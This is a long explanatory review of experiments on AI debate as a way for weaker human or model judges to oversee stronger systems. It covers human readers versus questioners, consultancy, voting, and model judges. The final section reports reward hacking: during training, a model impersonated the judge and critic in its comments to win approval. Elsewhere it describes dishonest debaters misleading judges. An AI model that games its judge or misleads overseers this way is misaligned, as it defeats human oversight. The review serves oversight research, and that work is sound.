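Assuming the debaters knew every answer, reading a debate closed 16.3 points of the 58.7-point gap between the judges and the debaters, or about 28%.

That share depends on the highest possible accuracy, which nobody measured. Carro and colleagues chose not to report how many answers Claude Opus 4.5 knew, because a debater also needs other abilities, such as arguing persuasively for something it knows to be false. If the model would have got 90% right, the share rises to about a third. It may have been impossible for anyone to score 100%, since the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them.

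The judges began at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the false statements were plausible and half the judges had a general belief that favoured those statements. Random guessing would therefore have closed 15% of the gap, so more than half of the 28% came from bringing misinformed people up to the level of chance. The final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so this group alone doesn't show that readers of a debate do better than chance.

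However, the same paper also has evidence from two other groups, who read the same kind of debate and answered again before going on to a discussion. Until the discussion, they had done exactly what the main group did.

| What people did after reading | People | Right before reading | Right after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Discussed it with other judges | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
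| Discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Across the three groups, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Their overall accuracy, 58.6% among 324 people, was also clearly better than guessing. But the average gain across the groups was 10 points, so the main group's 16-point gain was probably partly luck. If the debaters knew everything, the average gain closed about 20% of the gap between readers and debaters.

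### Using the lesson on another question

A judge might pick the right statement without learning anything that would help with a related question. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked about an accident in 2000. They would choose between the true statement, that it involved a commercial supersonic flight, and the false one, that it was a test flight that showed such aircraft couldn't work.

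Readers who were tested on a new question were right 50.6% of the time on the question they answered before reading the debate and 58.4% of the time on the new one afterwards. People who answered the question they had just read about scored about the same, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit of reading carries over to new questions. The evidence is weak, because the result wasn't significantly better than chance and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

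The test was also fairly easy, because all ten questions on a topic depend on the same general fact. A reader who learns that airlines once flew supersonic passenger jets can work out which statement about the accident is more likely. That reader has learned more than a verdict, but is still far from understanding aviation policy. Almost all of the learning was among people who had started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 31% before reading to 48% afterwards, while the accuracy of people with the right belief stayed just above 70%.

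### Which verdicts to trust

Readers had some idea of when they were right. People who had read a debate on the question they were judging were correct 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Raising the confidence threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 28% of the answers.

A developer could train a system only on the verdicts that judges are sure of. But this would discard most of the verdicts, and one in four of those left would still reward the wrong debater. The confident verdicts might also come mainly from easier questions, which would leave the system without feedback on the harder ones, where feedback matters most.

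After consultancy, judges' confidence rose by 16 points but their accuracy didn't improve. Similarly, in the COVID-19 experiments described below, people's confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after consultancy, though they were overconfident after both. Hearing an objection to each answer probably gives people a more realistic idea of how much they don't know.

### Voting helped, and talking didn't

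Since each judge is so often wrong, combining several judges' answers might work better. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met, then took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%.

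Part of this larger gain comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. If three independent judges each improve from 40% to 60% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 35% to 65%, so a 20-point gain becomes a 30-point gain. In the experiment, the individual judges improved by 13 points and their majorities by 19. Voting magnifies the debate's effect on individual judges, which is useful as long as most of them end up on the right side.

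A majority vote can do little to correct a misconception that most of the judges share. When at least two of the three judges started with the wrong general belief, the majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. Adding more judges of the same kind would tend to make the majority in such a group wrong more often.

After reading the debate, 127 people discussed it in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak but took no side. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% when they read the debate. After the discussion it was 62.2%, because six people had switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, but their confidence rose by another 5 points.

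This result is disappointing because research on tutoring had suggested that readers could make up for their silence by talking to each other. The students who watched a physics lesson in pairs could test an explanation by trying to solve the problem. The debate readers, however, were arguing about whether something had happened, and three people who don't know that can't work it out by discussing it. Discussion might help more with questions whose answers people can check, like the bat-and-ball problem.

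People who instead joined a chat with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of only three people. They could reply in the chat, but each message was limited to 50 words, and the models mostly went over a dispute the people had already read.

### COVID-19 and climate claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on subjects where people have strong opinions. Its COVID-19 experiment involved 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued for and against factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, and it cited sources for its arguments.

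These judges took part in the debates. In each of the three rounds, they had a turn to question either side, raise a problem or ask for clarification. Their results therefore can't show what a reader would have learned, but they are a useful comparison because they show how prior beliefs affect judgement when the judge can reply.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
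|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points from debate. The improvements in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, measure how much higher final accuracy was with debate than with consultancy. They differ mainly because mainstream judges got worse after talking to a consultant, while sceptical judges got better. The 4.7-point advantage could have been due to chance.

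The final version of the study adds claims about climate change, and its judges again interacted with the debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that across the two subjects, judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

Asking questions did little to protect judges from a dishonest consultant. Judges who began with the right answer on COVID-19 kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. An opponent who knows the subject seems to protect judges better than the chance to question a consultant who is misleading them.

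If the debaters knew every answer, the COVID-19 judges closed about 19% of the gap (6.9 of 36.8 points), almost the same as the 20% for everyone who read debates about technology. The experiments used different models, subjects and people, and the COVID-19 judges started from a much higher level, so the similar results don't show that asking questions adds nothing. In both experiments, human judges finished far short of what the debaters might have known, whether or not the judges could reply.

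### What holds readers back

A wrong belief about the general subject is one obstacle. In the technology experiments, people who began with a wrong belief improved more than the others after reading a debate, perhaps partly because they started so low. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44% in the main group, but it stayed below 50% in every version of the experiment, even though most of them had probably hardly thought about these subjects before.

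How much a general belief matters depends on how closely it is tied to the question. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements so that a wrong general belief always pointed to the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 claims, the link between belief and answer was less consistent. One correct claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Someone who firmly believes in masks might reject it because it sounds like criticism of masks, and a sceptic might accept it for the same bad reason. This is probably why the mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate before the debates.

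Another obstacle is that readers often can't check the fact that decides the debate. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side cites Concorde, a British and French airliner that entered service in 1976. The other replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A reader who remembers Concorde can settle the matter at once, but anyone else has only one side's word against the other's, even after two more rounds. The side that is right may sound more convincing because it can give names and dates, but a dishonest debater can invent those.

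A quick internet search would have settled this, but the researchers had to forbid searching because people could have used it to answer the question itself. A real judge could look some things up. Theoretical schemes for debate also assume that the argument ends at something the judge can verify directly, such as a single step of a computation, but in these experiments it usually ended at another assertion. The early reading-comprehension studies also suggest that being able to check claims matters, since judges were helped by quotations they could find in the story.

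The debates were also short, because Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep people's attention. That left little room to explain an unfamiliar technology, make a case and answer the opponent. Longer debates would probably change more minds, as the AI persuaders did when they could write more. But they would also give the dishonest side more room, and some people may not read the extra text. In the first reading-comprehension study, the typical judge with access to the arguments answered after 57 of the 90 seconds available.

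Finally, the technology debaters didn't know what their readers believed, so they couldn't respond to any one reader's doubts.

None of these studies compared a reader's update with that of a participant in the same debate, so it is unknown how much more the readers would have learned by voicing those doubts. The technology experiments had no one who could question the two sides during the debate, and the COVID-19 experiment, whose judges could question both sides, had no one who only read the transcripts. Its 448 debates, including the judges' questions, would be good material for an experiment that compares each judge with someone who only reads the same debate.

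## Does it help if the judge can ask questions?

In the most direct comparison so far, judges who could question two debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the finished debate. Khan and colleagues ran this comparison in the hidden-text setting, with the same questions and AI debaters in both formats.

### Two chances to ask

The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time of the experiment, the winter of 2023–24. They could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see, and they argued over a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 possible arguments, and another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

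Judges could see which quotations came from the story because a program checked them. It searched the story for any words a debater marked as a quotation, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled exact matches as verified and anything else as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. The program didn't check whether a debater had taken a sentence out of context, but Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

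In the interactive version, judges could write to the debaters after the first and second rounds, for example to ask for clarification or challenge a claim. Both debaters saw each message. Twenty-one judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions, divided roughly equally between the two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy.

The last two columns of the table show the share of the gap closed, assuming that people with the story would score 89% and 100%, respectively.

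| What the judge had | Accuracy | Share closed, ceiling 89% | Share closed, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 62% | 45% |
| Static debate | 88% | 97% | 70% |
| Interactive debate | 88% | 97% | 70% |

The 89% ceiling is uncertain because Khan and colleagues didn't test people who had the story, but borrowed the figure from the creators of the question set. They expect the true figure to be higher because they kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. The 60% is also a little uncertain because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. Debate probably closed between 70% and 97% of the gap, whether or not the judge could ask questions.

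The reader's share, measured by accuracy, was therefore about 100%. The judges' questions changed what the debaters wrote, though, so this isn't a matched-reader result. A debater who uses 50 of 150 words to answer a judge has 100 left for the argument. The questions could have helped judges understand but made the debates slightly worse, with the two effects cancelling out.

Consultancy allows a similar comparison. In the static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person read the transcript. In the interactive ones, people asked their own questions, but they weren't significantly more accurate than the readers. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically clearer in the static version (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048), which is weak evidence that asking one's own questions helps a little when there is no opponent.

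### Why the questions added so little

Khan and colleagues were surprised that questions didn't help, because asking them lets a judge steer the debate towards whatever still seems doubtful. The judges' mistakes suggest an explanation. The researchers recorded what contributed to each wrong decision, sometimes listing several causes. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater never used it.

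Only 9% of these debates were hard to follow, and the debater with the right answer failed to deal with a judge's question in only 5%. Grounding, in which people in a conversation check that they understand each other, helps clear up confusion, which was rarely the problem here. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence but can't say where to look for it.

The judges also seem to have paid more attention to the quotations than to the discussion around them. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the earlier trials, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding.

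Current models would probably find more of the decisive passages than GPT-4-Turbo. That should help the debater with the right answer, but they would also be better at choosing misleading quotations.

### A full participant who does worse

The judges in the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues took a much larger part. The debaters were human, mostly students from New York University's debating team, and they also took turns as judges. The judge could write up to 750 characters in every round. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, which gave them a reason to stop when they no longer expected to learn much.

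Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They started at around 50% because they didn't know the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. On those figures, debate closed 80% of the gap between 50% and 92.5%, and consultancy closed 56%.

The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points (p = 0.04). The two formats also didn't run at the same time. The debates began in February 2023, but the researchers didn't develop consultancy until June, and the participants changed over those months.

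Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). But the two debaters together wrote more per round than a consultant did, so debates were about 89% as long by average number of characters. Debates therefore reduced how often the judge had to respond much more than they reduced how much there was to read.

A judge in consultancy is a full participant who can ask anything, press for an answer and continue until satisfied. Yet these judges did worse than judges who heard two opponents, and their scores were worse than their accuracy suggests. The scoring rule rewarded confidence in the right answer and penalized confidence in the wrong one, with a further penalty for extra rounds. A judge who said "50%" and left at once would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. Even without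 the penalty for extra rounds, consultancy judges would have done no better on average than someone who always said "50%", because they were too often confident and wrong.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, compared with 74% in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

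Suppose the question is why a pilot abandons his ship. The consultant says the pilot was ill and quotes a line about his fever. In fact he left because he had secretly sold the ship, as the story mentions on an earlier page. The judge asks whether anything in the story points to another explanation, and the consultant says no. An honest consultant would also say no if the fever were the true reason, so the judge has learned almost nothing from the answer. In a debate, the opposing debater would quote the passage about the sale.

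An opponent also makes unchallenged claims more believable. Consultants supplied more quoted text per round than the two debaters together. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed the quotes because nobody had any other reason to believe them. When a debater makes a claim and a well-informed opponent can't refute it, the claim gains some credibility even without a quote. A consultant's claim gains much less from going unrefuted, because only the judge is looking for objections.

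Questions did help judges when the consultant lied badly. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% if it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues think judges could tell which side GPT-4 was on when they caught it in a bad lie. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, accuracy fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy and rose from 78% to 84% in debate, though neither change was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, judges' own questions protect them less as advisers become more skilful, while having an opponent in the debate protects them more.

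### Mistakes that only a participant can make

Judges were wrong in about 24 of the 154 debates. In 38% of these, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, a mistake a reader could make just as easily. In another 33%, the judge had ended the debate too soon. Some stopped after a single round, before either debater had replied to the other. Others stopped immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to their new reasoning.

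A reader can't make that mistake when the debate has a fixed number of rounds, which is partly why Khan and colleagues fixed theirs at three.

Michael and colleagues expect that training judges more, or requiring an extra round, would prevent many of these errors. It does seem that more careful judging could help. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Some of this was probably luck, because a judge with an 84% chance of being right each time would get 18 debates in a row right about once in 23 attempts, and as many as 19 people were judging.

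In 46% of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debaters had failed to use important evidence when they needed it, and the judge's questions evidently didn't make up for this. It was the most common problem with human debaters, and later with GPT-4-Turbo.

### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Consultants in these experiments defended the wrong answer half the time, so judges had good reason to be suspicious. But people who use an AI model normally expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

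In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered on their own, then questioned an early version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly and chosen them so that it was right on three of each person's four.

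Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. But anyone who had accepted the model's direct answers without asking anything would have scored 75%.

Questioning the model both helped and hurt. Each person had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people answered theirs correctly. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. The rest included slips and a person who already knew the answer. People also finished with the wrong answer on about 18% of the questions that the model had got right. There were three times as many of those questions, so people lost roughly 100 correct answers, more than the 72 they gained.

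Half the participants had read an AI-written argument for each answer before they began chatting. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the overall analysis showed no clear benefit. On the questions that the model had got wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that seeing the opposing case helps people in a way that questioning one adviser doesn't, even when they are free to ask for that case.

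The second study replaced the chat with online research. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its explanation, then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

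People were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour whatever supports an existing belief. Someone who confirms that the AI translated one Lojban word correctly may trust the whole translation more, even though the mistake is in another word. Paying some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer didn't remove the problem.

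A judge who already leans towards an answer will tend to ask questions that could support it, which is a problem for any plan that relies on the judge's questions. An opposing debater looks for the flaw in that answer, and so asks questions the judge would not have thought of. Hiding which answer the AI prefers should also help, though a judge may be able to guess.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, perhaps because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the good overall result could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which would have required little skilful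 questioning.

### Are people easier to fool when they take part?

Researchers on lie detection have compared interviewers with people who watch the same interviews, which is close to the matched-reader design. Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991), in *Interpersonal deception*, showed 50 observers recordings of interviews in which the interviewee either lied or told the truth. The interviewers believed the answers more often than the observers did and were worse at telling lies from truth. The researchers had predicted this, partly because an interviewer has to keep a conversation going while judging it. Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003) also found that participants in a conversation judged their partners more leniently than observers did and detected deception less accurately.

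The liar may also gain from the conversation. *Does participation affect deception success* (2001) sets out the case that a liar should prefer a dialogue to an uninterrupted speech, even though a speech gives them more control. One possible reason is that a liar can learn from the other person's questions which parts of the story need work.

However, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) reports that interviewers had to follow a script in the earlier studies that found observers to be at least as accurate, including one by Granhag and Strömwall in 2001. The interviewers therefore couldn't ask what they wanted to know.

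In Hartwig's study, thirty police officers, with an average of almost 22 years' experience, each questioned a student without a script. The student either had or hadn't taken part in a staged drug deal. Each officer also watched a video of a colleague's interrogation. The officers were right 56.7% of the time whether they were questioning or watching, which is not clearly better than guessing. There is no sign that asking their own questions helped, though thirty decisions in each role are too few to rule out a fairly large difference.

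Questions became useful when the suspect didn't know what evidence the interrogator had. In another of Hartwig's experiments, students either stole money from a briefcase in a shop or innocently handled the same briefcase. The interrogator had witness statements and fingerprints. A thief who heard this evidence at the start could invent an innocent reason for touching the briefcase, but one who heard it only at the end might already have denied going near it. Observers who watched the interrogations were right 61.7% of the time when the evidence came at the end, compared with 42.9% when it came at the start, so people can benefit from well-planned questions that somebody else asks.

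In another experiment, police trainees trained to hold back evidence in this way judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for trainees without this training.

The judge in the hidden-text setting is more like the officers without evidence, because the judge knows nothing about the story that could expose a lie. The opposing debater has read all of it. This suggests that the opponent is the better questioner and that the judge can benefit by reading the answers. The comparison is imperfect, because written debates have no faces or voices to misread, people can take their time, and an opponent can't surprise a debater who has read the same story. But the opponent can still supply the evidence the judge needs by quoting the passage that contradicts a lie.

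### What questions cost, and what the experiments could have missed

Interaction requires more of judges than the time it takes to type a question, because they have to come back after every round or wait while the debaters write. Michael and colleagues set aside times each week so that people would be available together. Khan and colleagues' judges spent over 1,000 hours on about 6,500 decisions across all their experiments, or at least nine minutes per decision, but the researchers don't give separate times for static and interactive debates.

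Several people can read a finished transcript whenever it suits them. When Khan and colleagues combined the answers of up to six judges, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Letting a single judge ask questions produced no measurable improvement. Some of the gain from combining answers may have come from having several different debates on the same question, so combining answers from six readers of one transcript might help less. The readers wouldn't need to meet, because researchers can count their votes, as Carro and colleagues did with some of their judges.

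However, Khan and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from questions. With about 240 decisions in each format, the difference between static and interactive debate has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, and the true margin is wider because the same judges and questions appear repeatedly. A rise in accuracy from 88% to 92% would be worthwhile, since it would remove a third of the judges' errors, but an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 880 independent decisions in each format. Recchia and colleagues planned their second study to detect an improvement of about 8 percentage points from the checklist, so it could also easily have missed one half that size.

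The choice of task may matter even more than the number of decisions. A short story contains few technical terms, and a judge can usually understand a quotation from it without help. A single question could help more in a technical debate, where misreading one word can keep a judge from following the argument. The reading tasks were a good test of whether a judge can get hidden evidence out of an expert, and an opponent helped with that much more than the judge's own questions did. But we can't learn much from these tasks about whether questions help a judge who can't follow the argument.

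## What happens when the reader of the transcript is an AI model?

Training takes far more verdicts than people can give, so developers who train debaters usually have another model judge. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI models for a single set of experiments, compared with 507 from people. The judge is often a weaker model, which stands in for people who know less than the systems they supervise. Kenton and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers may naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next.

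### Models that take part

In 2023, Du and colleagues had several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This method, called multi-agent debate, has no judge and ends in a vote.

The procedure often does better than a single copy of the model, but a simple vote on the first answers might too. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the two methods in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine.

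| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting accounted for all of the average gain, and discussion then reduced it. Much of Qwen's loss was in arithmetic, where the copies got 99% right by voting before any discussion and 76% after two rounds of it. On the five question sets that didn't involve calculation, Qwen's averages with and without discussion differed by at most about a point.

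A vote helps because the copies don't all make the same mistake at the same time. Discussion has no such built-in advantage. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, it doesn't raise the expected chance of a correct answer. Imagine each copy's belief as a bag with three red balls for the right answer and two blue balls for the wrong one. The copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. It then sees another copy's answer and adds a ball of that colour to its own bag. If the other copy started with the same bag, there is a 60% chance that the new ball is red, which makes four red balls out of six, and a 40% chance that it is blue, which makes three out of six:

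0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

On average, the copy's chance of being right stays the same. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. It can go up or down in any one discussion, but the best forecast of its next value is its current value.

The proof assumes that a model counts the answers it sees and ignores the reasons for them. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if copies give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more often right, their belief in the right answer rises on average. A good argument could have the same effect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with Hu and colleagues' theorem that discussion can beat voting if at least one answer is strong evidence of the truth.

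Which theorem fits better may depend on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), discussion helped the small model Qwen2.5-3B little compared with voting, but it consistently helped the newer Qwen3-4B.

Members of human groups also gained little from seeing one another's answers without the reasons, but a member who could explain the bat-and-ball problem usually convinced the rest. The comparison with models is limited because copies of one model have had identical training, so they have fewer new arguments to offer one another than people who know different things.

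Models seem to conform to majorities. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false general belief about a technology. In panels of three, the copies read a debate and then discussed it. In the discussion, 25% of those in the minority changed their answers, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of those in the minority and 5% of those in the majority changed their answers.

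Reading the debate had pushed the copies further apart. Accuracy rose from 91% to 97% among those with the true belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those with the false belief. The discussion then brought these figures to 85% and 15%. Average accuracy stayed between 50% and 51%, so neither reading nor taking part brought the panels closer to the truth. Carro and colleagues caution that the copies may partly have been following the instruction to hold a belief rather than weighing the evidence.

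### The same model as participant and reader

The matched-reader design is easy to run with models, because a fresh copy of a model starts with the same knowledge as the copy that took part in the debate.

For an AI model, the difference between reading a debate and taking part might be small, because a participant also reads the debate as text. Before each new round of multi-agent debate, it receives the question and the previous answers, including its own. A fresh copy of the model could receive the same text. The participant's main advantage would be that the others had responded to its points. It might also have access to its earlier private reasoning, if the software keeps that.

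Choi and colleagues tested something similar in a centralised version of multi-agent debate, where one model collects the others' answers and writes an updated one. After two rounds, this version averaged 65.5% with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama, about 8 points lower than when every copy revised its own answer.

This doesn't mean readers lose 8 points, because the models weren't working from the same transcripts, and the copies that revised their own answers also had the benefit of a vote at the end. With Qwen, the centralised version got only 43% of the arithmetic questions right, while one copy working alone got 81%, so something besides a lack of participation must have gone wrong. On the five question sets without calculation, the centralised version was less than 2 points behind.

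### Models as judges

The judge in a debate for oversight, unlike the models in these discussions, reads arguments from stronger models and decides between them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debate questions from nine sets. In three of these, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters could, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability.

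The table compares four judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy when they answered alone. The last column covers the five text-only question sets without hidden articles.

| Judge | Debate with a hidden article | Debate with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
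| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

When there was an article, every judge did best if the researchers gave it the article directly. Even a weak model did better with the article than with a debate about it between two stronger models.

The results without hidden articles are more relevant to overseeing systems that reason better than their judges. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 slightly or not at all. Carro and colleagues' model judges had similarly mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately than models in every format they tried.

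One possible reason, Kenton and colleagues suggest, is that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding didn't help and often made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning.

Debate was more useful for catching a strong model's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that when the strong model would have chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to reject that answer if an opponent attacked it than if a consultant defended it unopposed. But they were also somewhat more likely to reject the strong model's right answers in debates.

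### When a critic helps

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used newer models to test when debate helps a weak judge. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem and the whole exchange, then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic.

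The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with critic | Judges who checked, without critic → with critic |
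|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two, it was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. The judges in those two pairings also checked less when there was a critic, and tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checks what the critic says.

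This rule is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The Qwen3.5-122B gain also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and instead described the condition as a minimum level of ability that the judge needs.

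In the three successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. If the critic's own score is the ceiling, these readers closed almost the entire gap, while Carro and colleagues' human readers closed roughly 20%. But the ceiling is lower here because the critics made mistakes, whereas the 20% is measured against debaters assumed to know every answer. A judge could also have matched the critic by copying its opinion, which would be safe only as long as the critic had no reason to mislead.

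Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later arguments changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. On these tasks, the judge seems to benefit more from an informed second opinion than from a long exchange. A second consultant defending the solution didn't provide that second opinion, at least for the programming problems.

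The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong solution the most important kind of error to prevent in training.

### When debaters train against their judge

The debaters in those experiments hadn't been trained on the judge's verdicts. When debaters are trained this way, they change after each batch of verdicts while the judge usually stays the same, so they increasingly write for that particular judge. They learn to do whatever wins, whether that is explaining clearly or using capital letters.

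*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. An earlier attempt had found no significant improvement.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the risk in 2026 by imitating training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, and the researchers favoured those a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, favouring these more strongly raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy.

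Accuracy improved when the judge saw a critique of each solution before rating it. Selecting the most damaging critiques, as a stand-in for training the critic, made no clear difference. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and grid puzzles but hurt with formal mathematical proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so the differences between tasks may not replicate.

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues actually trained a model on mathematics problems. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. Debate raised the model's peak accuracy only slightly, but its effect after the peak was clearer.

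Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. The model began adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model didn't develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. For tasks without an answer key, this stability may matter more than a slightly higher peak, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

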